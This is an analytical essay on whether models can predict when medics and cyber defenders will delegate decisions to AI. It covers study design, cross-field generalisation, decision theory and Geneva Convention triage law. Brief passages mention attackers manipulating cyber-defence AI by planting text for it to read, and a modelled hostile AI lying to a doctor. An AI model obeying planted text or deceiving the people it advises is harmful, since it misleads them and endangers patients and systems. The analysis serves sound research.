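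Testing many attributes or models causes a similar problem, even with held-back data. Suppose researchers try 20 useless models on 16 new medics, half of whom delegate. The best of the 20 will have an AUC of about 0.78 on average, by luck.

In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) had 55 Colombian students choose an AI, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide in each of 30 situations. They built a separate model for each combination of guide and situation, possibly as many as 150. They report average precision "up to 0.863", which is their best result, not a typical one. This figure is hard to interpret without the base rate, because if 80% of students chose the AI in some situation, ranking them at random would score about 0.80.

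They also conclude that people who distrust other humans turn to AI. This may be true, but the students had to pick one of five guides, so those who ruled out priests and adults were more likely to pick the AI even if they trusted it no more than other students did.

Leakage occurs when information about the answers gets into the predictors. SoarTech risked this by having participants judge decision-makers on the same cases it had used to profile them. If leakage occurred, the model would predict well on those cases and much worse on new ones. Chung and Yang introduced a different leak by using all 130 people to pick the seven most promising of 28 characteristics, then testing the model on a fifth of those people. This made the test too easy, although most of the seven may be real predictors, since chance would produce only one or two significant characteristics out of 28.

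A trust rating a medic gives after delegating can also give the model information about the decision it is meant to predict. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) avoids this by predicting each choice from the belief the person reported before making it.

### Preregistration

The best protection against choosing a favourable analysis is to publish the plan, with a date, before collecting the data. For a triage study, the core of the plan might read:

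We will profile 64 medics on merit, using 40 probes each, and calculate alignment as 1 − JSD. Each medic will then decide whether to delegate 12 new cases to each of two AIs, with the option to refuse. We will fit the model on 48 medics and test it on the other 16. The model succeeds if its Brier score is lower than the score from always predicting the 48 medics' delegation rate.

This settles the attribute, the formula, the cases, the split and the standard for success. It should also specify whom to exclude and how to handle missing answers. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards if they label the results as exploratory.

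A team that already has a model can go further and register its coefficients, so that nobody can adjust the model to fit the new medics. But a team can follow a registered plan faithfully and still get a misleading answer if the plan is flawed, for example because it uses the same cases for the profile and the outcome.

### Predictions of new people's choices

Few published studies predict what new people will hand to an AI. The chess study is one of the most careful, although its players divided each move with the AI in either role and never handed over the whole decision. These are its results for players left out of the training data:

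| Information in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Eye movements and timing | 0.51 |
| Timing, state of the game and the player's earlier choices | 0.55 |
| Position on the board | 0.61 |
| All of these | 0.66 |

The position on the board, a feature of the situation, was the most useful single source of information. The full model's accuracy works out at about 61%, the same as always predicting that the player will keep the same role. Its AUC shows that it predicted who would switch and when better than chance, but not well enough for software to change roles on a player's behalf.

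*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) reports higher figures for predicting whether students adopted ChatGPT's answers to quiz questions. Models that used students' behaviour were right 73% to 78% of the time, compared with 52% to 71% for models that used only the text of the conversations. One of the strongest predictors was how closely a student's prompt resembled the quiz question, which can be measured only once the student is already asking the AI for help. It could help software detect reliance as it happens, but a commander deciding which medics to send out with triage software needs a prediction before any of them has used it.

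## Carrying the measures from triage to cyber defence

A model that predicts what new medics will delegate could still fail outside medicine. DARPA chose cyber defence as the second field for its In the Moment programme, and some decisions there have much the same structure as triage.

Suppose an intruder is copying records from a hospital server that also runs the wards' drug charts. If the security team isolates the server, the theft stops, but nurses lose the charts and surgeons have to postpone operations. If the team leaves it connected, care continues, but the intruder may steal more or reach other machines. The team doesn't yet know how far the intruder has got, and experienced defenders could reasonably disagree.

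Security specialists describe such choices in terms of three goals. Confidentiality means keeping data from people who shouldn't see it. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data without permission, and availability means that the people who need a system can use it. Every option gives up some of at least one goal:

| Option | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server now | Stops further theft | Stops further tampering | Wards lose the drug charts |
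| Keep it running and watch the intruder | More records may leak | The intruder could change doses | Care continues |
| Rebuild it from last night's backup | Stops the theft, unless the intruder gets back in | Removes recent tampering, along with today's genuine entries | Wards lose the charts for some hours |

### How the two fields differ

Responding to a cyber attack seems to meet DARPA's definition of a difficult decision. In *Understanding the Critical Role of Expert Intuition in Cyber Incident Response*, Schaltegger, Ambuehl and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 experienced responders and found that they build a provisional story from a few clues. Under time pressure, they gather just enough evidence to start containing the attack, which gives them time to investigate. Other cyber decisions fit the definition less well. For example, decisions about substantially changing a defensive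 posture can be slow, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025).

Even the urgent decisions differ from triage in ways that could affect delegation:

| | Triage | Cyber defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | Patients in front of the medic | Often people the defender never meets |
| How visible it is | Wounds and vital signs, mostly visible | Theft may leave few signs |
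| Speed | Minutes, sometimes seconds | Seconds for automated attacks, weeks for some investigations |
| Feedback | The patient's condition changes, though this may not show whether the choice was right | The defender may never learn what isolating a server prevented |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo a death | Staff can reconnect a server but can't recover a secret |
| Adversary | Injuries don't react to the medic's plan | The attacker changes tactics |
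| Habits of automation | Medics usually sort patients themselves | Spam filters and antivirus software already act without asking |

The difference in reversibility makes priorities harder to measure. A defender who isolates the hospital server may care most about confidentiality, or may just prefer the mistake that is easier to undo. Researchers can separate these motives by varying how long it would take to restore the server, say five minutes or two days. People may also delegate more readily if they can reverse what the AI does. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous cyber defence, asks whether anyone has rehearsed the rollback and whether a qualified person could have intervened in time.

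The deepest difference may be that cyber defenders face an adversary who can try to mislead the AI, which medics doing triage don't have to worry about. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Army Cyber Institute, describes defenders who have only a partial, noisy and often delayed view of their networks, and attackers who can move at machine speed. Attackers can also manipulate an AI by planting text for it to read.

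An attacker could also exploit a close match between an AI and its commander. If the AI is always as reluctant as the commander to shut down hospital systems, an intruder who discovers this can hide there safely. Defenders might therefore want an AI that shares their priorities but is harder to predict than they are.

### Four meanings of "it generalises"

Someone who says that the triage results generalise to cyber defence could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

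| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The same attributes exist in both fields | Interviews and probes in which cyber defenders differ along the same lines as medics |
| The same person scores alike in both | Profiles of the same people in both fields, with enough probes to make each score reliable |
| Alignment predicts delegation in both | A delegation experiment in each field, using profiles from that field |
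| A model fitted in one field works in the other | Predictions from the triage model, with its coefficients fixed before anyone collects cyber data |

Some triage attributes have plausible counterparts in cyber defence. A defender who scores high on the search-or-stay attribute might leave a half-cleaned server to hunt for other infected machines. Affiliation could mean protecting one's own organisation before a partner's. Personal safety has hardly any counterpart, since cyber defenders are rarely in physical danger.

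The programme's cyber work uses confidentiality, integrity and availability instead. These describe what a system needs, and a defender's ranking of them may largely reflect the employer's priorities. The same person might put availability first at a hospital and confidentiality first at an intelligence agency. Researchers would then be measuring the demands of a job rather than a personal tendency.

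Alignment could predict delegation in both fields even if the fields shared no attributes. Medics would only need to prefer an AI with their medical priorities, and defenders one with their security priorities. But a medic's triage profile would then not help tune her cyber AI.

Transferring a whole model is harder, because the model has to predict how often people delegate as well as whom they prefer. Suppose a triage model predicts that 40% of defenders will delegate, but 75% do, because they are used to automatic blocking. The model might rank the defenders perfectly by how likely they are to delegate and still give nearly all of them the wrong probability.

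### Why a trait may not carry over

Psychologists have encountered this problem when studying risk-taking. In 2002, Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz published a questionnaire on risks in several areas of life, including money, health, recreation and ethics. They found that people who took risks in one area were often cautious in another. The differences depended more on how risky and rewarding each activity seemed to people than on their attitude to risk itself.

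The same could happen between triage and cyber defence. A medic who avoids a dangerous procedure might leave a compromised server running, because she knows how the procedure can go wrong but has little idea what a thief could do with the server's records. Her choices would look inconsistent even if her attitude to risk were the same in both.

There is also evidence for a general tendency to take risks. In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues gave about 1,500 people 39 measures of risk-taking and found a common factor alongside narrower ones. The common factor appeared mainly in self-reports, while behavioural tasks agreed poorly with those reports and with one another. A questionnaire that predicts caution in both triage and cyber defence would therefore be weak evidence that people make similar choices in both.

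### Whether a score means the same thing

Before comparing scores between triage and cyber defence, researchers need to check for measurement invariance, which means that a given score reflects the same amount of the attribute in both fields. Suppose a person of average loyalty favours their own side in 30% of triage probes but 80% of cyber probes, because protecting the employer's network is part of the job. A score of 60% would then indicate strong loyalty in triage and weak loyalty in cyber defence. An AI tuned to 60% in both fields would favour its own side more often than this person does in triage and less often in cyber defence.

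To pass the check, the probes should group together in the same way in both fields, so that answers meant to show loyalty don't partly reflect technical knowledge. A given difference in loyalty should also change people's answers by the same amount in both fields. Finally, people with equal loyalty should have equal average scores across the two fields, a condition the example fails.

If that last part fails, researchers can still test whether the most loyal medics are also the most loyal defenders, because shifting everyone's score by the same amount doesn't change a correlation. But the shift would distort the predictions of a model that used raw scores. Researchers could express each score relative to the average for that field, although this would hide any real difference in average loyalty between the fields.

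Psychologists usually test measurement invariance by giving identical questions to different groups. The questions for triage and cyber defence can't be identical, because the subject changes from patients to servers. Researchers would need pairs of questions with the same structure, and even a well-made pair might differ in ways that nobody noticed.

### Correcting for unreliable scores

Noisy scores make two traits look less related than they are. Suppose the same people complete loyalty probes in both fields, with a reliability of 0.6 in triage and 0.7 in cyber defence, and their scores correlate at 0.30. To estimate the correlation between the underlying traits, researchers divide by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

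0.30 / √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.30 / 0.648 = 0.46.

The traits would then share about 21% of their variation (0.46²), compared with 9% for the scores. Even if the traits were identical, the scores would correlate at only about 0.65, so an observed correlation of 0.30 is not as weak as it looks.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty. With 64 people, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.51. The correction widens this to 0.09 to 0.78, even if we treat the two reliabilities as exact, so the traits could be almost unrelated or very similar.

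The uncorrected value of 0.30 is the right one for tuning a cyber AI from a medic's triage score, because the AI's developers have only noisy measurements. The corrected value estimates what perfect measurements would show.

### In the Moment's cyber work since 2025

In 2025 DARPA told bidders that it had "just added cyber defense" and was exploring generality more systematically. Kitware has since used simulated networks to test defence agents, some trained by trial and error and others built on language models.

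The most detailed published work is *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), from Kitware. In it, an attacking program moves through a network of 16 machines while a defending program watches for intrusions, removes malware, sets up decoys and restores machines. The researchers first trained the defender to protect the network without rewarding it for protecting three servers that matter for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

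They then built a second decision rule, which favours whatever action best serves a chosen goal. At each step, the two rules are combined:

chance of an action = (1 − α) × chance under the trained defender + α × chance under the goal-based rule.

An operator can change α during an attack without retraining anything. At 0, the defender behaves as before, and at 1, only the chosen goal counts. Another version stays at 0 until it sees that an attack has affected a relevant server, then switches to 1. For comparison, the researchers also retrained the defender with a bonus for serving the goal. These are the results for confidentiality, against an attacker that targets the three servers:

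| Defender | Steps on which its action served confidentiality | Score for protecting the rest of the network (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Only watches | 0% | −3,199 |
| Trained, not aligned | 0% | −588 |
| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | 53% | −991 |
| Fully aligned (α = 1) | 100% | −3,648 |
| Switches after an attack | 52% | −970 |
| Retrained with a large bonus | 90% | −723 |

Retraining gave the best compromise here but failed on larger networks. For availability, the retrained defender's alignment fell from 89% with 16 machines to 6% with 46. The mixed and switching defenders stayed near 50% at every size.

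The fully aligned defender protected the rest of the network worse than one that took no defensive action. This matters for any later test with people, because security analysts might share the fully aligned agent's priorities but still reject it for neglecting everything else. In triage, by contrast, the aligned and baseline AIs should be about equally skilled.

"Aligned" also means something different here, because Mujtaba and colleagues set the target at the highest possible value for one goal, whereas the triage studies matched an AI to a measured person. The simulation also doesn't fully capture the hospital's dilemma of having to sacrifice one goal for another, because it defines the goals largely by which servers they cover. Confidentiality covers two servers, integrity covers two and availability covers all three, so an agent told to favour availability also protects both confidentiality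 servers.

No people took part in the experiment, and Mujtaba and colleagues leave learning from human feedback to future work. In the Moment has published no results from human participants in cyber defence, which McVay and colleagues list only as a possible direction for future research. Kitware says the programme's second phase shows that its approach is transferable, but the published evidence is about tuning machines. Whether a match affects cyber defenders' trust or delegation is still unknown.

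### What security analysts let AI do

Other researchers have studied the people who would delegate decisions to AI. Many of these people work in security operations centres, where analysts monitor an organisation's networks and sort alerts, most of which are harmless.

Surveys suggest that few analysts want AI to act alone. Help Net Security's *One in three security teams trust AI to act autonomously* reports an industry survey in which 10% of analysts trusted AI to do so, compared with 29% of security teams overall. In the same survey, 38% of executives were willing to let it act independently. Answers differed between groups, as they did between military officers and cadets.

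Such questions also leave the AI's action undefined. Falowo and Bou Abdo (2025), in *Empirical Study on Automation, AI Trust, and Framework Readiness*, asked 194 US professionals yes-or-no questions about trusting AI without human intervention and letting it contain attacks, so a single answer covers actions as different as blocking one laptop and disconnecting a hospital's records.

Interviews give a better idea of what people will and won't delegate to AI. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They worried that relying too much on AI would make them miss real attacks, yet many felt that competition left them little choice but to adopt it. In *Navigating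 Autonomy*, 27 security experts, mostly senior managers, weighed trust, the type of task, its benefits and its risks when deciding how much autonomy to give AI.

*Adapt and Overcome* surveyed 103 people using ten descriptions of an AI teammate responding to incidents, followed by 22 interviews. It concludes that an AI's autonomy can depend on how predictable the team's tasks are and how far formal procedures govern them. By that standard, the hospital dilemma should be among the decisions people are least willing to delegate.

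Records of actual use are rarer. In a ten-month study of one organisation, 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to the now-old GPT-4. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that the largest share of queries, 31%, concerned understanding, analysing or writing commands. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reports that the analysts used the model to make sense of evidence rather than to make decisions for them.

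The best recent evidence comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). Two researchers worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre for about 14 months and built an AI that investigates an alert and drafts a report. Six other analysts used it on 108 real alerts. They kept at least some of its text in 91% of cases, agreed with its verdict in 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%.

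Even 69% overstates how often analysts accepted a proposal to act. In 38 of the 108 cases, the AI classified the alert as harmless and made no recommendation. In the other 70, analysts kept the recommendation 36 times, or about half. They deleted it in the remaining 34 and filed the report with no action, though in at least two of those cases somebody had already dealt with the threat. An analyst can therefore accept nearly all of an AI's findings and still reject the action it recommends.

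Local knowledge explains some of the disagreement between the AI and the analysts. The AI was often unsure about a type of connection that looks suspicious but is ordinary on a network full of students. The analysts knew it was ordinary and closed the alerts as harmless. Such disagreements are weak evidence of different values, so a study of matching would have to give both sides the same background facts.

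One finding does resemble what the matching hypothesis predicts. Analysts could rewrite the AI's standing instructions, and some gave it their own investigation routine and report layout. Banstola and colleagues report that the more analysts shaped its behaviour, the more comfortable they became trusting its output. But people who already like a tool may be more willing to adjust it, and sharing a routine with the AI is different from sharing priorities with it. Also, two analysts supplied 81 of the 108 cases.

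In all of this, people relied on the AI but didn't delegate decisions to it. The AI could look things up but couldn't change any system, and a person closed every case. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) gave an AI more autonomy in a simulated centre, where it eventually isolated machines by itself under set rules. But the amount of human oversight depended on the complexity of the incident, so the AI's growing autonomy doesn't measure what each analyst would have chosen to delegate.

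Studies that do offer the choice will have to present each AI in the same way. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found that the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts could lead analysts in a simulation to rely too much on an AI or stay sceptical of it. If only the matched AI sounded confident, researchers could mistake the effect of its tone for the effect of the match.

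### The decisive study

A convincing test would follow the same people through both fields. It needs participants who understand both, because a medic who knows nothing about servers would answer cyber probes as a layperson. Hospital emergency managers are a promising group, since they may have to plan for mass casualties and for the loss of computer systems. The study could run as follows:

1. Interview managers about hard decisions of both kinds, and choose an attribute that appears in both, such as search or stay.
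2. Write matching sets of probes, and have specialists confirm that both answers to each are defensible.
3. Profile every participant in both fields, in random order, and repeat both profiles a month later.
4. Publish the predictions, including the coefficients of a model fitted only to earlier triage data.
5. Offer each participant new cases in both fields and several AIs of equal skill. One matches their triage profile, one their cyber profile and one another participant's profile. Participants can always keep the decision.

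The repeated profiles show whether a person's profile changes more between triage and cyber defence than from one month to the next. The choice between AIs shows whether that difference matters to participants. If their two profiles differ and they prefer the AI with their cyber profile for cyber cases, a triage profile isn't enough for cyber defence.

A study would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a cross-field correlation of 0.30. It would need about 320 to estimate that correlation to within 0.1, which probably means recruiting from many hospitals.

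| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Scores agree across fields, and people prefer a match in both | One profile could tune AIs for both |
| Scores don't agree, but people prefer a match in both | Matching works, but each field needs its own profile |
| People prefer a match only in triage | The hypothesis may not apply to difficult decisions in general |
| The triage model ranks cyber choices well but gets the overall rate wrong | It may need only a new starting point, estimated from a small sample of cyber choices |

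## Judging whether the predicted delegation is deserved

Predicting that a medic will let an AI triage her patients doesn't show that she should. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024), a podcast about the In the Moment programme, describes the aim as AI that people are "willing to trust" without being "foolish to do so". The programme's numerical targets for trust and delegation cover only whether people are willing.

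Specialists in disaster medicine also didn't treat users' trust as enough to justify full delegation. *SDMPH 10-year Anniversary Conference Modified Delphi Study* (Weinstein, Cuthbertson and colleagues, 2024) asked a panel of about 35 to rate statements from 1 to 7 in up to three rounds. The panel agreed that users won't trust AI with life-or-death triage unless its values demonstrably match theirs (an average of 6.1). It reached no consensus on whether AI aligned to human values could make treatment decisions fully automatically (an average of 3.5). These are opinions, mostly from North Americans, and Turek, who had presented In the Moment at the conference, co-wrote the paper.

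An AI could copy a medic's priorities perfectly and still mistake a collapsed lung for a panic attack. The medic might not discover such errors from an experiment made up of difficult cases, because those cases have no right answer to check the AI's against.

### Values, accuracy and reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (December 2025) sets out when delegation is rational, based on how closely the agent's values match the person's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach (the decisions and options open to it). The person is usually unsure about all three.

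Trusting an AI with every possible decision is extremely demanding. Even if the AI shares a medic's values, she has to trust its beliefs totally, which means that whenever she learns it expects an option to be worth at least some amount, she must expect at least that much too. If its values might differ from hers, she must agree with it about which of any two options is better once she knows its beliefs and values.

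The condition is strict because "any decision" includes those that expose a disagreement. If the AI gives blame slightly more weight than the medic does, that difference will reverse the choice between some pair of patients.

Limited delegation requires much less. If the AI only chooses which burn patient to fly out first, and none of the patients caused the fire, its views on blame don't matter. The paper's example about accuracy is an agent so underconfident that it puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and 40% when rain is impossible. Someone with no idea whether it will rain should still let this agent accept or refuse a simple bet on rain. It will turn down some bets she would have taken if she had known its forecast, but on average it never does worse than she would alone.

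Greater reach can make an agent the better delegate, but it can also make the agent's mistakes more harmful. Software that can redirect every helicopter in a region, for example, could do far more harm by mistake than a medic in one tent.

The paper assumes that people and machines have consistent beliefs and preferences, though it acknowledges that neural networks often don't. Its results are therefore a benchmark for rational delegation. A less consistent AI would only make unlimited delegation harder to justify.

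### When the less aligned AI is the better delegate

Suppose a medic faces 100 decisions. In 80 of them, one choice is clearly right once someone has read the patients' condition correctly. The other 20 are contested, and she cares that the choice reflects her own priorities. She is rushed and can choose between two AIs or decide for herself:

| | Clear-cut decisions right (of 80) | Contested decisions made her way (of 20) | Total |
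|---|---|---|---|
| Medic alone | 56 | 20 | 76 |
| Closely matched AI | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| More accurate AI | 76 | 10 | 86 |

If every decision matters equally to her, she should choose the more accurate AI, even though it agrees with her on contested cases no more often than chance. It gets 16 more clear-cut decisions right, while the matched AI makes 10 more contested decisions as she would. The matched AI would be better only if a contested decision mattered to her more than 1.6 times as much as a clear-cut one. That seems unlikely in most triage, because a clear-cut mistake can kill someone who would have lived, whereas both options in a contested case are defensible.

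Which AI is the better delegate depends on the mix of cases. If only 40 decisions were clear-cut and 60 were contested, the matched AI would score 90 and the more accurate one 68. But a medic who saw only contested cases would probably prefer the matched AI with either mix. A forced choice on those cases could predict her preference well and still lead her to the worse delegate.

Better information can also cost more than it is worth. In one of the paper's examples, an expert charges $50 to decide whether to open a box that may contain a gain or a large loss. By the paper's scoring method, the client should hire him. But by ordinary expected value, his choices earn about $23 on average, so the client would do better to leave the box shut. For a hospital, the equivalent of the fee might be the time staff spend setting up and checking the software.

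The paper also suggests finding the best delegate by trial and error, but warns that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Medics could do some of this trial and error in simulations.

### Whether trust is the right goal

The example above assumes that the medic knows which decisions are coming and what each is worth to her. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that research on trust often makes such assumptions where they don't hold. They distinguish "small-world" problems, whose options and possible outcomes are known, from "large-world" problems, where even the goals may be unclear. Calibrated trust makes sense only if someone can judge how well the machine performed, which may be impossible in a large-world problem.

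They give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in the fog as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the AI about the distance, but distance may have been the wrong thing to consider. Waiting, turning back or calling a more experienced hiker might have been better.

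Benk and Sokol therefore want AI to help people work out their goals, their options and how to decide, as well as what to choose. Delegation is only one way of deciding. People can also follow a rule or proceed in small steps. In triage, a medic comparing two AIs that could assign the last helicopter seat might never ask whether a truck could take the other patient. Experiments with fixed options can't detect this kind of failure.

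The best reply, from Jessica Hullman and colleagues in 2025, uses decision theory to argue that researchers can say participants made a mistake only if the experiment fully specified the decision problem. Otherwise, researchers can only describe what participants did. Benk and Sokol answer that this requirement excludes the most interesting problems.

That is a real drawback, but without some standard nobody could say that a medic trusted an AI too much, or that help with her goals improved her decisions. Benk and Sokol accept that judging the quality of a decision process is difficult, and they don't claim that trust is irrelevant. Researchers can test calibration on clear-cut cases and separately check whether the software addresses the same problem the medic is trying to solve.

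### How much to tell an AI that may be misaligned

A person who can't tell whether an AI shares her goals can limit what it knows. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses a doctor who chooses which patient attributes to reveal to an AI before it advises on treatment. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores −1, and not treating scores 0. The doctor knows how many patients need treatment overall, so the AI can't report figures that contradict this, but she doesn't know how the attributes relate to need.

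Suppose that 30% of patients need treatment and she will accept mistreating at most 10%. She can reveal an attribute that singles out 10% of patients. A helpful AI might use it to identify people who all need treatment, while a hostile one might lie and have her treat 10% who don't. But the hostile AI can't persuade her to treat the other 90%, because she treats a group only if at least half its members need it. Half of that group would be 45% of all patients, and she knows that only 30% need treatment.

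A hostile AI has more room to lie when need is closer to half. If 40% of patients need treatment, these are the best and worst possible results per 100 patients:

| Patients the attribute singles out | Helpful AI | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Just under 20 | +20 | −20 |
| 40 | +40 | −60 |

In the last row, the hostile AI claims that the need is among the other 60 patients, and she treats all 60 without benefit. If she weights the results by how likely each kind of AI is, she should reveal the 40-patient attribute when the chance of a hostile AI is below one in three, the 20-patient attribute when it is between one in three and one in two, and nothing when it is higher. When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, revealing a less useful attribute has no advantage. She should then reveal the most useful attribute if the AI is more likely to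 be helpful than hostile, and otherwise nothing.

Fudenberg and Liang also consider a doctor who can limit how informative the attributes are. If fairly few patients need treatment and she is moderately worried about the AI, she should reveal attributes that identify small groups who definitely need treatment, and group everyone else together. The AI can then give decisive evidence for treating someone, but never decisive evidence against it.

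The model doesn't fit triage exactly, because an AI whose priorities differ from a medic's isn't trying to harm her, and doing nothing isn't a safe option worth 0 when care is scarce. But limiting the AI's information can still limit harm. Software that isn't given a patient's unit can't favour the medic's own unit, unless it infers the unit from other data.

### Preferences that the law forbids

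Favouring one's own unit is a problem even if the AI is skilled and the medic fully agrees with it. Article 12 of the *Geneva Convention (I) for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* allows "only urgent medical reasons" to set the order of treatment. It also forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, political opinions and similar criteria. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise rules out any distinction among the wounded except on medical grounds.

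A plain reading of the rule suggests that some of the attributes measured in medics are compatible with it and others are not:

| Attribute | Compatibility with the rule |
|---|---|
| Number of lives saved | Probably compatible, since chances of survival are a medical matter |
| Quality of life | Doubtful, since expected function is a medical forecast but not an urgent need |
| Merit | Conflicts, since blame is not a medical reason |
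| Affiliation | Conflicts, since a patient's unit or side is not a medical reason |
| Personal safety | Mostly a separate question, since medics owe care only as far as is practicable |
| Search or stay | Compatible if the aim is to reach patients in greater need |

An AI breaks the rule of treating patients by medical need if it treats a comrade with a broken arm before an enemy prisoner who is bleeding to death, however much the medic trusts it. Civilian emergency medicine follows much the same principle, so a drunk driver should be treated before the person he hit if his injuries are more urgent.

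Favouring a comrade is harder to judge when injuries are equal. Dstl describes affiliation as a preference between patients with comparable injuries, so medical need can't determine who goes first. Choosing the comrade would still be a distinction on non-medical grounds, whereas tossing a coin would not.

Language models may rarely leave a decision to chance. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked several models, which are now old, to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could opt for a coin toss. In a set of 14 dilemmas without that option, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the answers from each of eight models. Training on a few human decisions made the models express indecision more often, though still not quite as people do. Dickerson and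 colleagues warn that when a model always gives the same answer, it makes one option look authoritative and harder to contest.

Whether the software follows the Convention's rule depends on its settings. *DecisionFlow* defines high fairness as choosing by objective need instead of affiliation, which is close to the Convention's wording, but its high setting for moral desert would break the rule.

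In the Moment measures such preferences because experts differ. CSIAC, a US defence information centre, says that capturing the characteristics behind experts' decisions may be essential to making algorithms trustworthy. McVay and colleagues describe difficult decisions as having "multiple right answers".

This is a good reason to measure merit and affiliation, but not to copy them. If a preference is unlawful, an answer that expresses it isn't one of several right answers, even if the preference is common among experts. Measuring such preferences could show which medics need more training in the law. McVay and colleagues' presentation doesn't discuss the Convention.

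A safer design would discard unlawful options first and apply the medic's profile only to the rest. A medic who strongly favours her own unit might trust this AI less. That would count as a failure under DARPA's targets, even though the AI would be behaving correctly.

Some of the programme's ethics and law advisers took part in the 2024 podcast, but little of their analysis is public. According to Weinstein and colleagues, the disaster-medicine panel's views also feed into the programme's ethics process through workshop discussions. The panel agreed that the ethical issues with AI in mass-casualty response had not been thoroughly analysed. Another project, *ATRACT* (2026), has aimed from the outset to build a robotic triage system that complies with the laws of armed conflict and medical ethics. It limits the system to supporting human decision-makers.

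### Who answers for the decision

Surveys suggest that people want a human to make medical decisions, even if that human is imperfect. In *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Rojahn, Palu and colleagues (2023) surveyed 203 Americans in 2021. Respondents strongly preferred human professionals to AI as decision-makers, although they thought humans were more likely than AI to make culturally biased decisions. Rojahn and colleagues point out that when an AI's decision leads to a death, it is unclear who is to blame. Relatives may want to know that whoever was responsible did their best or feels regret.

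People can still be held responsible for a decision delegated to software. The medic can answer for choosing to delegate, including whether the software suited these patients and whether she ignored signs that it was failing. Her commander can answer for approving the software and training her, and the developers can answer for its skill and any faults they knew about. The people who chose which attributes it can express also bear some responsibility. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) includes an essay on accountability that stresses how much discretion DARPA's programme managers have.

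Matching an AI to a person could obscure who made a decision. If an AI copies a medic's profile, other people may treat its choices as hers, including ones she would never have made. If it copies a pool of experts, a soldier may feel that the experts made the decision, though none of them saw the patient.

Letting the medic override the software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2023, DARPA reported that Turek expected the work to support both fully automated decisions and decisions a human could override. But ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy report on military autonomy, argues that human supervision turns into rubber-stamping when machines work too fast for people to follow. If software sorts a casualty every five seconds and a medic needs 20 seconds to check one, she can check only a quarter of its decisions, and it would be unfair to blame her for missing a mistake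 among the rest.

People may also delegate to avoid blame. Participants in Karlsruhe were more likely to hand over choices they found difficult, which fits this explanation, but they may have been unsure what to do. Researchers could test this by telling half the medics in an exercise that they will have to justify every outcome to a review board, and the other half that they will have to justify only the decisions they make themselves. If the second group delegates more, avoiding blame is part of the reason. Medics who regularly hand over the hardest choices would also get less practice at making them, which would matter if the software failed.

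### Hiding the AI from participants

In the British trials, Dstl told participants only afterwards that the "medic" they had judged was an AI. Research ethics codes usually allow this kind of concealment if the study couldn't work without it, the risk is low and the researchers explain everything afterwards. The trials arguably meet the first two conditions, since knowing about the AI could change people's judgements and no real patients were involved.

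However, withholding a fact is easier to defend than creating a false belief. Researchers could tell participants beforehand that each decision-maker may be a human or an AI, without saying which. This would keep the comparison blind without leading anyone to believe they were judging a colleague. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data once they learn which decision-makers were AIs.

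Decision profiles need protection too. A profile might show that a medic would treat comrades before more badly wounded enemies, which could damage her career if her commander saw it. Medics who expect this may give the answers they think they should, which would make the profile useless as well as unfair to them.

The case for hiding that a decision-maker is an AI applies only to research. In practice, a medic needs to know that she is delegating triage decisions to software so that she can allow for the mistakes software makes.

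### Winning trust that is not earned

A model that predicts who trusts AI easily could help a hospital decide which medics need more training before they use it. A company could use the same model to find the hospitals least likely to question a weak product. The company could also profile each medic and tune the product to her priorities, which might raise her trust without making the product better at triage.

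Trust earned for one purpose can also carry over to another. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* warns that developers could adapt a drone built to find and assess casualties for surveillance or even targeting. Under the Geneva Conventions, medical units used for acts harmful to the enemy lose their legal protection. Medics and patients who had accepted the drone as a medical tool might keep trusting it after its purpose changed.

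To detect unearned trust, researchers should include a flawed AI in their experiments and tune it to participants as carefully as the skilled one. Suppose that tuning raises delegation to a skilled AI from 50% to 85%, and to a flawed one that misses a quarter of haemorrhages from 20% to 55%. Tuning has then increased delegation to both by 35 percentage points, despite their difference in skill. Researchers who tested only the skilled AI would report this as a success. They should therefore give medics evidence of each AI's skill and report both delegation rates. Nobody should tune an AI to its users until it has passed tests of competence and lawful behaviour.
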